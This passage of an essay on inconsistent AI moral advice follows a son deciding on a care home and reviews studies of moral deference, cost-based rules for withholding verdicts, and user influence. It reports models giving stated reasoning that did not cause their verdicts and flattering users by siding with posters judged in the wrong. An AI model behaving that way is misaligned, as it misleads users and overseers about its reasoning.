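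This protection depends on his using his own credence. The verdict shares ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 across the five wordings. If he had used each share as his credence, his best option would have varied with the wording, from keeping her at home to a tie between the trial and a permanent move.

The result also depends on the method.

| Method | Choice at 0.6 | Credences at which the choice changes |
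|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Move | 0.5 |
| Borda voting | Move | 0.5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Trial stay | 0.3 and 0.9 |
| Parliament (trial stay better than the lottery on both views) | Trial stay | 0.1 and 0.7 |

With either of the first two methods, a single "wrong" verdict that lowered the son's credence from 0.6 to 0.43 would switch his choice from a permanent move to no move. A person with an unstable adviser therefore has a practical reason to prefer the other two methods, whatever he thinks of the philosophical arguments. Those two methods agree with each other at credences between 0.3 and 0.7.

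The decision is so robust because the home offers a trial stay. If it offered only permanent places, expected choiceworthiness would favour moving if the son's credence were above 0.75 and staying if it were below. A single "permissible" verdict that raised his credence to 0.82 would then change his choice, so the assistant's instability would matter a great deal. He should then look for better evidence than another run or, preferably, an option he could reverse.

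He should also test the scores. At a credence of 0.6, the trial stay beats staying at home only if it scores above −10.5 on the wishes view. He scored it at −3 because he assumed that his mother could really come back. If the family would give up the house in the meantime, or if she would see the trial as a trick, −15 might be more accurate, in which case he should keep her at home. He can find out by talking to her and his sister.

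### AI systems built on these methods

A developer could build such a method into the assistant, so that users receive a considered recommendation instead of a random draw from conflicting verdicts. In an early attempt, *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki trained three small language models, each on examples labelled for one theory: utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics. They combined the outputs by expected choiceworthiness and gave each theory equal credence, because roughly a third of philosophers in a survey favoured each of the corresponding families of theories.

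On a test of everyday moral judgements, the combined system agreed with people 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. Expected choiceworthiness may not have caused the improvement, because combining several models often raises accuracy and the study did not compare the method with a plain majority vote. The test also left out dilemmas, where the method would matter most. The duty-based model scored each act by the probability it assigned to the act being permissible. That probability might be high only because the case resembles the training examples, even if the reasons for the act are weak.

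Three doctoral students in philosophy then compared the system with Delphi, an earlier model that learned from ordinary people's moral judgements. All three thought neither system would help an expert, and two thought neither would help anyone else. They wanted reasons, which neither system gave.

Later work raises other problems. For their robot, Szabo and colleagues define credence as the extent to which a society supports a moral theory. This might suit a machine that acts in public, but a user who wants to know what is right may not want the calculation to weight each theory by its popularity. When Moore and colleagues gave their compromise problems to language models, the models' choices differed markedly from people's, so an assistant asked for a fair compromise may not offer one that people would recognise as fair.

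Dickerson and colleagues tried to train four open models to express indecision. They used 40 choices from each of 132 people about which patient should get a kidney, training the models on the first 30 and testing them on the last 10. In the version with a coin-flip option, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 65.8% of people's responses after training, up from 45.2%. None of the models used the coin flip before training, and they used it often afterwards. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. An assistant trained this way would say it was undecided more often, but mostly in cases where people had made a choice.

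## Using the reasons instead of the verdict

The son had to supply the scores in his last calculation himself, because the verdicts "permissible" and "wrong" didn't tell him how good or bad each option was. The rest of each answer may be more useful, since two answers with opposite verdicts can both correctly mention that his mother might fall and that she loves her house. He can check and weigh those points without deciding which verdict to believe.

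### Ten answers, six considerations

He copies every reason from the ten answers, leaving out the verdicts and any emphatic wording. He then merges the reasons that make the same point, such as "she might fall" and "living alone is dangerous". In this invented case, merging reduces 23 mentions to six considerations.

| Consideration | "Permissible" runs that mention it (of 6) | "Wrong" runs that mention it (of 4) | What would settle it |
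|---|---|---|---|
| She could get badly hurt living alone | 5 | 1 | Her doctor, who now calls the risk moderate |
| Visiting carers could make her home safe enough | 1 | 3 | A home-care agency's assessment and a price for daily visits |
| She wants to stay in her own home | 3 | 4 | Asking her what she would miss most and what she would accept |
| People with dementia can't make this decision | 2 | 0 | An assessment of whether she can understand and weigh this choice |
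| A move could confuse and distress her | 0 | 2 | The nurse who knows her, then the trial stay |
| Caring for her may be wearing the family out | 2 | 0 | An honest talk between the son and his sister |

Variation between runs helps at this stage. If a consideration comes up in 20% of runs, the chance of missing it is 80% with one run, 51% with three and 11% with ten. The possible distress of a move appears only in two answers with the verdict "wrong", so he would have missed it if he had kept only the answers that agreed with the majority. But how often a point comes up doesn't show how important it is, because a point that one model repeats in seven answers is still one point. Majorities on separate points can also contradict the majority verdict, as in the three-run example.

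Next he checks the factual claims with sources other than the assistant. In two answers, the assistant assumed that people with dementia can't decide where to live, which is often false in early dementia, so he crosses that out and asks whether his mother can make this decision. He also looks for what is missing. He had written in his question that he thought she would be safer in a care home, and the assistant took this for granted in all ten answers, so he should ask the home how often residents fall and who is on duty at night.

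Then he asks which answers would change his mind. If the nurse expects the trial stay to distress his mother, he should lower the stay's score on both the safety view and the wishes view. The trial stay had an expected score of 3, compared with 0 for staying at home, so lowering it by more than 3 points on both views would make staying at home the better choice. He could also ask the assistant which fact would change its verdict, but the reply is only a prediction. To test it, he has to ask the question once with that fact and once with its opposite, as he did with the doctor's statements.

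Finally, he weighs the considerations himself. The doctor can say how likely a fall is, but not how much risk is worth accepting so that a woman can stay in her own house.

A user with less time can open two new conversations and ask for the best case for moving her in one and the best case against it in the other. This is quicker than waiting for both sides to turn up by chance, but a system asked for only one side is more likely to include weak arguments, so checking them matters even more.

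### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Some philosophers would tell the son to work through the reasons even if his assistant never changed its verdict. They are part of a debate about moral deference, which means adopting a moral belief because someone else says it is true.

#### Hills and moral understanding

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that someone who simply trusts a moral verdict misses out on moral understanding, a grasp of why the verdict is true. She describes this as a set of six abilities. A person who has it can

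- follow someone else's explanation
- explain the matter in her own words
- draw the conclusion from the reasons
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case
- give the right reasons when told the conclusion
- do the same in a similar case.

Suppose a neighbour asks the son whether she may move her father, who has agreed to go. The verdict "permissible" in his own case wouldn't help him answer her, but knowing how much depended on his mother's wishes would. Hills also thinks that an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. She does allow deference by children, and by adults with good grounds for thinking their own judgement too biased or flawed.

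Hills thinks that people usually can't come to understand something just by being told it, because understanding involves abilities that take practice. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* replies that testimony can provide understanding when the exchange is cooperative and the listener doesn't merely defer. Questioning an assistant about its reasons might be such an exchange, though the argument concerns testimony in general.

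Contradictory answers are a problem for Hills's account, because nobody can understand why an act is wrong if it isn't wrong. At most one side of the son's ten answers could therefore give him understanding in her sense. Dishaw (2024) offers a way to avoid this problem in *The Object of Moral Understanding*. He describes a journalist, Anna, who is about to travel to a conflict zone and must decide what to tell her family. She sees that the truth would frighten them and that hiding it would mean lying. She decides to lie, which Dishaw stipulates is the wrong choice. She still has partial moral understanding, because she correctly sees how each fact bears on what to do.

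A language model's answer can be partly right and partly wrong, whether or not the model understands anything. An answer with the wrong verdict may still correctly present the mother's distress as a reason against moving her. So the son has good reason to keep the considerations on both sides.

#### McGrath's puzzle

In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asked why moral deference seems odd. On a podcast with Pierson and Gibert, *#13 Sarah McGrath*, she compared an ordinary case of deference with one that seems strange. In the ordinary case, a man turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction. In the strange one, a man explains that he is a vegetarian because his wife told him eating meat is wrong and he believes her, although it seems fine to him.

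McGrath distinguishes pure deference, in which the adviser is supposed to be better at moral judgement, from impure deference, in which the adviser knows more of the relevant facts. If the assistant knows about a kind of home care that the son has never heard of, he can rely on the assistant for that information once he has checked it. Accepting its verdict of "wrong" when he already has all the same facts would be pure deference.

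In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, the abstract for an August talk at the Australian National University, McGrath (2026) sees no objection in principle to pure deference as a source of moral knowledge. She says its shortcoming is that it leaves a person unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She argues that this explains a range of cases involving artificial moral advisers better than recent accounts based on authenticity do.

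On McGrath's view, even if the assistant were perfectly consistent, the son could not explain to his mother why she had to leave her house. He could only say that the assistant had called it permissible. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead attributes the oddity of moral deference to deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than you are. If that is right, the son needs some reason to think the assistant judges better than he does, and its inconsistent verdicts make such a reason harder to find.

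#### Sliwa's and Enoch's defences

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that people rely on moral advice all the time and are often right to. In one case, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money, and they ask a friend because they have a stake in the answer. In other cases, the friend may be better at telling a rude email from a polite one, or a racist joke from a merely distasteful one, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

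The son has the first of these reasons to seek advice, because a care home would make his own life easier. But Sliwa doesn't extend her defence to controversial questions. Her example is Eleanor, who decides that eating meat is wrong because a generally reliable friend says so. Many other reliable people disagree, and if Eleanor had asked one of them, she would have believed the opposite. Sliwa compares this to asking one expert about a painting whose authenticity other experts dispute. The son is in Eleanor's position even though he has only one adviser, because he could have come to believe the opposite by asking the same assistant again. An assistant that always said "permissible" wouldn't solve the problem, because reasonable people would still disagree about the case.

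According to the abstract of *Moral Deference*, a version of Enoch's *A defense of moral deference* (2014), people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong when all else is equal, and this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert.

The argument depends on the adviser lowering the risk. With a 60–40 split and no idea which verdict is right, the son can't expect a single run to be right more often than a coin flip, so he has no duty, on Enoch's view, to follow it. If the assistant were steady and he had good grounds to consider it an expert, Enoch might tell him to defer, while Hills would prefer him to think it through. Enoch also suggests that people are uneasy about deference partly because it means relying on opaque evidence in moral matters. Asking for reasons should help with that, provided they are the real reasons for the verdict.

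### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

An assistant can give a sensible explanation that had little to do with its verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues looked for mismatches between models' moral explanations and their choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Each model answered each dilemma three times under each of three instructions: simply answer, reason step by step, or reply as a moral philosopher. This produced more than 600 answers.

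Another model then sorted the explanations into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasoning at the lowest stages is based on punishment and self-interest, at the middle stages on social expectations and rules, and at the highest two on abstract principles such as human rights.

| Stage of the explanation | Models | Typical human figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
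| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5–6 | 86% | about 20% |

The average stage ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00 across the models, and the three sets of instructions made no significant difference to it. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training to produce answers people approve of has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

For most models, the explanations broadly matched the choices. The statistical association between them was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models consistently gave high-stage explanations for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

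These mismatches are hard to interpret. Kohlberg's stages classify justifications rather than choices, and people at several stages could choose to steal the drug. Kasat and colleagues treat the similar scores across dilemmas as evidence that models weren't responding to the particular problem. But two answers about the care home could both score 5 while reaching opposite verdicts, if one appealed to the mother's right to choose and the other to her right to protection. They acknowledge that the top stages resemble what training rewards, which could make their argument circular, and that people still need to check the scores.

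The results give the son a reason to ignore lofty language. If nearly every answer appeals to dignity or rights, whatever the dilemma, those words don't show that the model handled his question carefully.

#### Evidence about causes

An explanation can also match a verdict perfectly without having caused it. Kasat and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can systematically misrepresent what led a model to its answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, routinely gave reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. Neither study was specifically about moral verdicts. *Who Convinced Whom?*, the debate study described earlier, also suggests that the written reasoning may not have caused the verdict, because models had often switched to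 their final answer before they wrote any reasoning.

Reasons can influence a verdict only if they come before it. If an answer opens with "Yes, it would be wrong", the reasons after it cannot have caused that verdict, and they need not match any hidden reasoning that came first. In the study of Reddit dilemmas, asking for reasons first changed many verdicts. Even then, the reasons may only justify a verdict that was already likely.

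The son's earlier tests show how a user can check whether the stated reasons are the ones that affected the verdict. Most of the "permissible" answers he received said that living alone was dangerous for his mother, and adding a doctor's opinion either way changed the verdicts a lot, so her safety did affect them. The phrase "put her in a home" also had a large effect, but an answer to a question with that phrase would probably discuss her right to choose and never mention the verb "put".

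In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues more generally that AI moral advisers should be judged by what they do. He says older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed that a system's workings could be inspected, but people can't do this with language models, whose outputs also vary by chance. He proposes ten behavioural criteria, including sensitivity to context. There is still little testing of this kind. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) write in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* that evaluations of models' reasoning focus almost entirely on factual subjects, even though users also rely on models for questions with no objective answer to check against.

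#### Why the reasons can still be worth weighing

Suppose the assistant answered "wrong" only because of the word "put", then explained that a move could distress someone with dementia. The explanation would be wrong about why the assistant gave that verdict, but the distress would still be a reason not to move her if the nurse confirms that it is likely. Likewise, a lawyer's argument can be sound even if she makes it only because a client pays her.

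To rely on a verdict, the son has to trust whatever produced it. He can check a reason without that trust, by asking the nurse whether it is true and himself whether it matters. Knowing what caused the verdict is important if he wants to predict how the assistant would answer once the facts change, or to give the verdict itself some weight.

But he can't check considerations that never appear. A biased assistant could leave the same point out of every run, or describe one side's reasons more vividly than the other's. So he should add his own reasons, and ask his sister and the nurse what they think matters before he shows them the list.

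### Finding a reason for what you already want

An assistant that argues well for both sides can help a user justify whatever he already wanted to do. If it answers "permissible" 60% of the time and "wrong" 40% of the time, the son has a 94% chance of getting at least one "permissible" in three tries. His sister, who wants their mother to stay at home, has a 78% chance of getting at least one "wrong". Each could then show the other several good paragraphs in support. Even if the verdict never varied, either of them could ask for the best case for one side.

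The whole method may be risky for people who seek advice because they don't trust their own judgement. Sliwa points out that they may do badly if they keep deliberating afterwards, because they can reason their way out of advice they don't like. Working through a table of considerations is that kind of deliberation. If the son is exhausted and badly wants the move, he might do better to give the list to a friend with no stake in the outcome. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* likewise advises people who ask a model to also ask a friend.

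If he weighs the reasons himself, he should first write down which way he leans and what would change his mind. He should then check both sides equally hard, and not demand written proof that carers could keep his mother safe while accepting the care home's brochure without question. He can also try each reason on a similar case, in the spirit of Hills's fourth ability. If he thinks the family's exhaustion justifies moving his mother against her wishes, he should ask whether his own children's exhaustion would justify moving him against his wishes.

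His sister can also mark how much each consideration matters on her own copy of the table before they compare. If they differ only over whether carers could make the house safe, the agency's assessment may settle it. If they agree on the facts but she gives their mother's wishes twice the weight he does, they need to discuss that difference with their mother.

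## When a deployer should qualify or withhold moral advice

The son can check reasons and compare notes with his sister because he has seen the verdict change. Most users ask once and have no sign that the system might have given the opposite verdict in another conversation. The deployer can test for such changes, so it has to decide what those users should see. How careful it needs to be depends on how strongly a verdict affects the reader.

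### What a verdict does to its reader

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports the trolley experiment mentioned at the outset. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers asked each question in a new conversation but also changed the wording, so the contradictions could come from the wording as well as from run-to-run variation.

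A week later, 1,851 people in the United States each read one of six of these answers and then judged a trolley case. In the "switch" case, someone diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In the "bridge" case, someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The analysis covers the 767 who could afterwards name both the source and the direction of the advice.

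The advice shifted judgements in both cases. In May 2023, the same team ran a follow-up using only the bridge case to test whether ChatGPT's arguments caused the shift. In this study, published as *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 1,269 participants read a recommendation with or without its supporting sentences. The table gives the percentage who judged it right to push the stranger.

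| Experiment and stated source | Advised to push | Advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, moral advisor | 72 | 17 | 55 |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 63 | 25 | 38 |
| 2023 with reasons, moral advisor | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| 2023 with reasons, ChatGPT | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| 2023 without reasons, moral advisor | 78 | 19 | 59 |
| 2023 without reasons, ChatGPT | 77 | 23 | 54 |

A gap of 38 points implies that at least 38% of these readers would have judged differently if they had read the opposite answer. The effect on all readers may be smaller, because people who couldn't recall the advice were probably less affected by it. Neither experiment had a group that judged without advice, so the results don't show which recommendation moved people more.

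Disclosing that advice comes from an AI system may weaken its influence somewhat, but most of the influence remains. Krügel and colleagues conclude that naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference, which slightly overstates their result. With ChatGPT named, the gap was 17 points smaller in 2022, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and 14 points smaller in the matching comparison in 2023. Rotterdam School of Management describes a similar result from a study of unethical advice, in which people who knew that the advice came from an AI system behaved no differently from people who didn't.

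Readers also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. In the 2022 experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. But the judgements participants said they would have made on their own still differed depending on which answer they had read.

Including reasons did not measurably increase the advice's influence, although participants found advice with reasons more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people faced with two bad options welcome any way out and find a justification afterwards. If so, a deployer might remove much of the influence by giving reasons without a verdict. The experiment can't confirm this, because every participant saw a verdict.

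#### Everyday choices and a bad adviser

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied more familiar choices than trolley problems, which few users will ever face. One example was whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when a stranger offers $300. In their first study, 189 people in the UK read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. Answers differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale between the two kinds of advice. Whether the advice was attributed to GPT-4o or to a philosopher made no significant difference. Those who read the selfish advice rated its quality at only 39 out of 100 on average.

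Their second study, with 490 participants, bears directly on whether a warning would help. Participants first judged a dilemma and then asked a live model their own questions. For some, the model had secret instructions to give useless answers. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the model recommended potted plants and daily interpretive dance. Participants then saw ordinary advice on the original dilemma and judged it again. Those who had dealt with the useless model rated the model far lower, but the study found no sign that they gave its advice on the dilemma less weight.

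A user who has learned that an assistant is unreliable may still follow its next answer if it looks sensible. According to the paper's abstract, a third study found that advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with no reasons, while obviously absurd reasons may have put them off. Contradictory moral advice is usually well written, so that reaction won't protect users much when two plausible answers disagree.

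#### Flattering advice

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much, can push a verdict in the wrong direction, as well as chance. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

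This last figure limits how much a user can learn from a model's approval. If the Reddit judgements were correct, models that approved of every blameless author would still be only about twice as likely to approve of a blameless author as of one at fault (1/0.51 ≈ 2). Newer models may flatter less, but a deployer should test this before trusting an assistant that tells users they behaved well.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. Those who received endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted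 fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Neither a less friendly tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated significantly reduced the effect on their judgements.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval, so they don't show how much endorsement raised people's confidence and how much criticism lowered it. Users may misread an assistant that withholds its verdict in the same way. If it gives the son a warm, balanced answer about how hard this must be for him, he may conclude that he has permission to move his mother.

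#### Trust and usefulness

A deployer can't rely on user ratings to reveal any of these problems. Participants in the flattery study rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for similar questions. A company that uses such ratings to improve its assistant could reward the most harmful answers.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The study used 20 dilemmas from the column and gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing so that style would not reveal the author. In a pilot, ethicists, clergy, business students and members of the public rated the two sets of advice similarly useful. When choosing directly between the two, participants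 preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

The main study divided 642 people into three groups. Before seeing any advice, participants preferred a human expert in 72.6% of dilemmas. The figure was 53.2% among those who saw both pieces of advice with their sources, and 46.3% among those who saw them without sources. Some of the first drop may come from a change in the question, from whose advice people would like to receive to which advice was more useful. The second drop is a cleaner measure of how much labeling advice as AI reduces people's preference for it.

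The study measured how useful the advice seemed and didn't check whether it was right. It also didn't test whether GPT-4 would give the same advice twice, and people might have rated an opposite answer just as useful if it had the same polished style. But the study suggests that seeing fluent answers for themselves can make people more willing to use an AI adviser, whether or not its verdicts are stable.

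### What a deployer can offer instead of a verdict

Withholding a verdict need not mean sending the user away. The table compares six possible responses.

| Response | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | The verdict is steady, and there are other grounds for trusting it | The user doesn't learn about any doubt that remains |
| A verdict with the split disclosed | The verdict is fairly steady and the user wants one | The user follows the verdict and ignores the split |
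| Reasons without a verdict | The split remains once the facts are settled | The user takes the missing verdict as approval |
| A request for missing facts | One or two facts would change the verdict | The user guesses at facts he doesn't know |
| Referral to a person | Someone else can assess the facts or talk to those affected | The user has nobody to ask, or can't afford to |
| Refusal | Any help would make serious harm more likely | The user loses the facts and reasons as well |

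When the son asks his original question, the assistant should first ask about the doctor's opinion and his mother's consent, because both affected the verdict in his tests. Asking about these would help him more than a long list of qualifications. If he replies that the doctor thinks his mother cannot safely live alone, the assistant can answer a more specific question, on which its verdicts hardly vary.

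If he instead replies that the doctor considers the risk moderate, the verdicts still split. The assistant could give the considerations for and against, and mention the trial stay. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023) to the first ChatGPT study, also recommends asking for arguments on both sides. The assistant should say that the lack of a verdict doesn't mean the move is acceptable, since readers may otherwise assume it does.

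Some users will find qualified advice less helpful. In four of the 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, participants who had seen the AI's advice favoured it less than other participants did before seeing any. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these cases were less emotional, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, and that Appiah had given clear directions while GPT-4 was more abstract. People who ask a small practical question may reasonably want a plain answer.

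If the deployer discloses a split, it should explain what the numbers mean. For example, "In 20 separate conversations, this assistant answered 'permissible' 12 times and 'wrong' 8 times. This does not mean there is a 60% chance that the move is permissible." The experiments above did not test such a notice. They told people only that the adviser was an AI system, and learning that it also gives the opposite answer might have a stronger effect. Still, the result with the useless adviser is a reason to doubt that the notice would work, so a deployer should test it on users before relying on it.

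A referral works best when it says whom to ask and why. The son can act on "Ask her doctor whether daily visits would make the house safe", but if he is told to "consult a professional", he has to work out which professional could settle a moral question. HealthDay (2026) quotes Cheng as going further and saying that, for now, people who want personal advice should not use AI as a substitute for other people.

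### A rule for answering or declining

To decide when to give a verdict, a deployer can compare the average cost of answering with the cost of declining. Suppose a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 10 and declining costs 3. If e is the chance that the verdict is wrong, answering costs 10e on average. This is less than 3 only when

e < 3/10 = 0.3

In general, a deployer should withhold a verdict when the chance that it is wrong exceeds the harm of declining divided by the harm of a wrong verdict. This assumes that the user acts on the verdict. If only some users do, a wrong verdict does less harm on average, so the deployer can accept a higher chance of error.

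The figures are invented, but a deployer can at least work out what goes into them. Declining might carry a loss of 3 because the user then asks a friend who is wrong a quarter of the time, an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and spends an afternoon doing so, which adds 0.5.

The error bound from earlier provides a first test. With an underlying split of 6 to 4, at least 40% of runs are mistaken, so the question fails the test whichever verdict is right. With a 9 to 1 split, the minimum is 10%, which is below the limit, but 90% of runs are mistaken if the rarer verdict is right.

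To go further, the deployer has to estimate how likely it is that the more common verdict is right. Call this probability q, and let s be the share of runs that give that verdict. The chance that a single run is wrong is then

e = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

| Share of the more common verdict | Lowest possible error | Confidence needed to get below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Impossible |
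| 0.8 | 0.2 | Above 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Above 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Above 0.70 |

Even when a system is unanimous, q must be above 0.70 to justify a bare verdict, and unanimity can't show that it is. The deployer needs other evidence. For instance, it could ask people with relevant experience to judge similar cases without seeing the assistant's answers. If nearly all of them agree with the assistant, a verdict may be justified. They would agree with it about stealing a mother's savings, but they would probably disagree with each other about the care home, and in that case a bare verdict isn't justified, however consistent the assistant is.

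The deployer also has to allow for chance in its own repeated runs. After nine "permissible" answers in ten runs, the underlying share of "wrong" answers could still be as high as 39% (the one-sided 95% limit), which would fail the first test. Eighteen "permissible" answers in twenty runs would lower that limit to about 28%, just enough to pass.

One kind of mistake may do more harm than the other. If the system mistakenly tells the son "permissible", his mother may lose her home without good reason. If it mistakenly tells him "wrong", she may stay in a house where she could fall. A deployer that rates the harm of the first mistake at 20 and the second at 10 should require an error chance below 0.15 before it shows "permissible" and below 0.3 before it shows "wrong". But if it routinely showed one verdict and withheld the other, users would soon learn to infer the withheld verdict, and the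 advice as a whole would lean one way.

### When to make the rule stricter

A wrong verdict is worse when nobody can undo the harm. If the family would have to sell the house at once, the harm from a wrong verdict might be 30 instead of 10. With the harm from declining still at 3, the limit falls to 0.1, and a 9 to 1 split no longer passes even the first test.

High stakes alone don't have this effect, though, because they can also raise the expected loss from declining. If the son turns to the same friend, who is still wrong a quarter of the time, the expected loss from declining is now 0.25 × 30 + 0.5 = 8 and the limit is 0.27, hardly stricter than before. The case for withholding depends on what he does with the delay. If he uses it to get a medical assessment and talk to his mother, and this cuts his chance of error to 5%, the expected loss from declining is only 2 and the limit drops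 to about 0.07. An assistant that withholds a verdict on an irreversible choice should therefore tell the user what to find out before committing.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. People who scored high on "personal fear of invalidity", roughly a dread of making the wrong decision, were more influenced by advice from both ChatGPT and experts, regardless of how much they trusted AI. Such people may be especially likely to ask an assistant whether they are doing wrong. A service for exhausted carers, teenagers or people in crisis should tolerate less inconsistency before it qualifies or withholds advice. It should apply that stricter limit to every user, since it can't assess each person's state of mind from a few lines of text.

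Deployers should be cautious with users outside these groups too. In the flattery experiments, adjusting for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the results.

An unreliable verdict can look steady when only one wording is tested. When the son first tested the system, the short list of facts produced "permissible" in nine runs out of ten, and "put her in a home" produced "wrong" in eight out of ten. Each split passes the first test on its own, but the two favor opposite verdicts. If half of all users wrote the list and half wrote "put her in a home", 55% would get "permissible" and 45% "wrong", so at least 45% would get a mistaken verdict. A deployer should therefore apply the rule to the average over several wordings that state the same facts.

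If an assistant shows signs of flattery, the deployer should limit its approving verdicts more strictly than its other verdicts. Before release, the deployer can repeat the son's test, in which the user says he feels sure the act is right or sure it is wrong, with enough runs to detect a moderate effect. The deployer can also write the same conflict from the other person's side. If the assistant tells the son he may move his mother but tells the mother he may not, it is agreeing with whoever is asking.

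### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked of their models

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that when a user asks a question such as whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should not answer for them. It should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also says they should not flatter users and should take an objective point of view by default.

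The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It also discourages deliberate vagueness, and notes that openly declining to answer need not be vague. By that standard, an assistant with no reliable verdict on the care home would do better to tell the son so plainly than to give him three paragraphs of hedging from which he has to guess one.

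OpenAI's announcement and the cost rule give the same result in the care home case, but they use different tests. The test in the announcement is whether a decision is personal and high-stakes, while the rule's test is how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. A woman who asks whether it would be wrong to leave a husband who beats her faces a personal, high-stakes decision, but the answer is clearly that it would not be wrong. An assistant that offered her a list of pros and cons could do real harm.

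A deployer should check the current versions of these documents, because both companies revise them, and should still run its own tests.

### Objections to withholding

#### Paternalism

When the verdicts split 6 to 4 and the deployer has no other evidence, a single run is little better than a coin toss. A user then loses nothing of value if the assistant withholds its verdict but still gives him the reasons. An adult who asks for a verdict may resent a company that withholds it for his own good, but that objection is weak in this case.

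The objection is stronger when the verdict carries some information. Suppose 95% of runs agree and the deployer is 70% confident that they are right. The chance of error is then 0.32, just above the limit. But the deployer's figures of 10 and 3 are guesses at what matters to this user, who may choose different ones. Here it would be more respectful to tell the user about the split and the deployer's doubt, and to give the verdict if he still wants it.

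The experiments found that moral advice influenced people at least as much when they thought it came from a human moral adviser, and nobody concludes that friends should stop giving opinions. Users may be unable to properly consent to an influence they underestimate, but that alone doesn't seem to be enough reason for an assistant to withhold advice. The assistant differs from a friend because it may give the next person the opposite opinion for no reason.

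#### Worse advice elsewhere

People who get no verdict from an assistant may ask someone with a grudge, search a forum or follow their first impulse rather than consult a wise friend. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers in the study of The Ethicist, told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that everyone now has access to "the highest quality ethical advice" at any time. His evidence is about perceived usefulness, so it doesn't establish that the advice is sound. But he is surely right about access, since someone awake at three in the morning with a confused parent has few advisers to choose from.

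The rule can account for this through the loss assigned to declining. For a user who has nobody to ask and would be wrong 40% of the time on his own, the expected loss from declining is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 = 4.5, and the limit rises to 0.45. A 6 to 4 split would then pass the first test. The deployer's confidence q that the majority verdict was right would still need to be above 75%, since only then is 0.6 − 0.2q below 0.45.

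A lonely user has the most to lose if the system withholds advice, but he may also be the most easily swayed by it. A sensible response is to leave out the verdict and give him more of everything else, including the relevant considerations, questions he could answer himself, and the number of a carers' helpline answered by a person.

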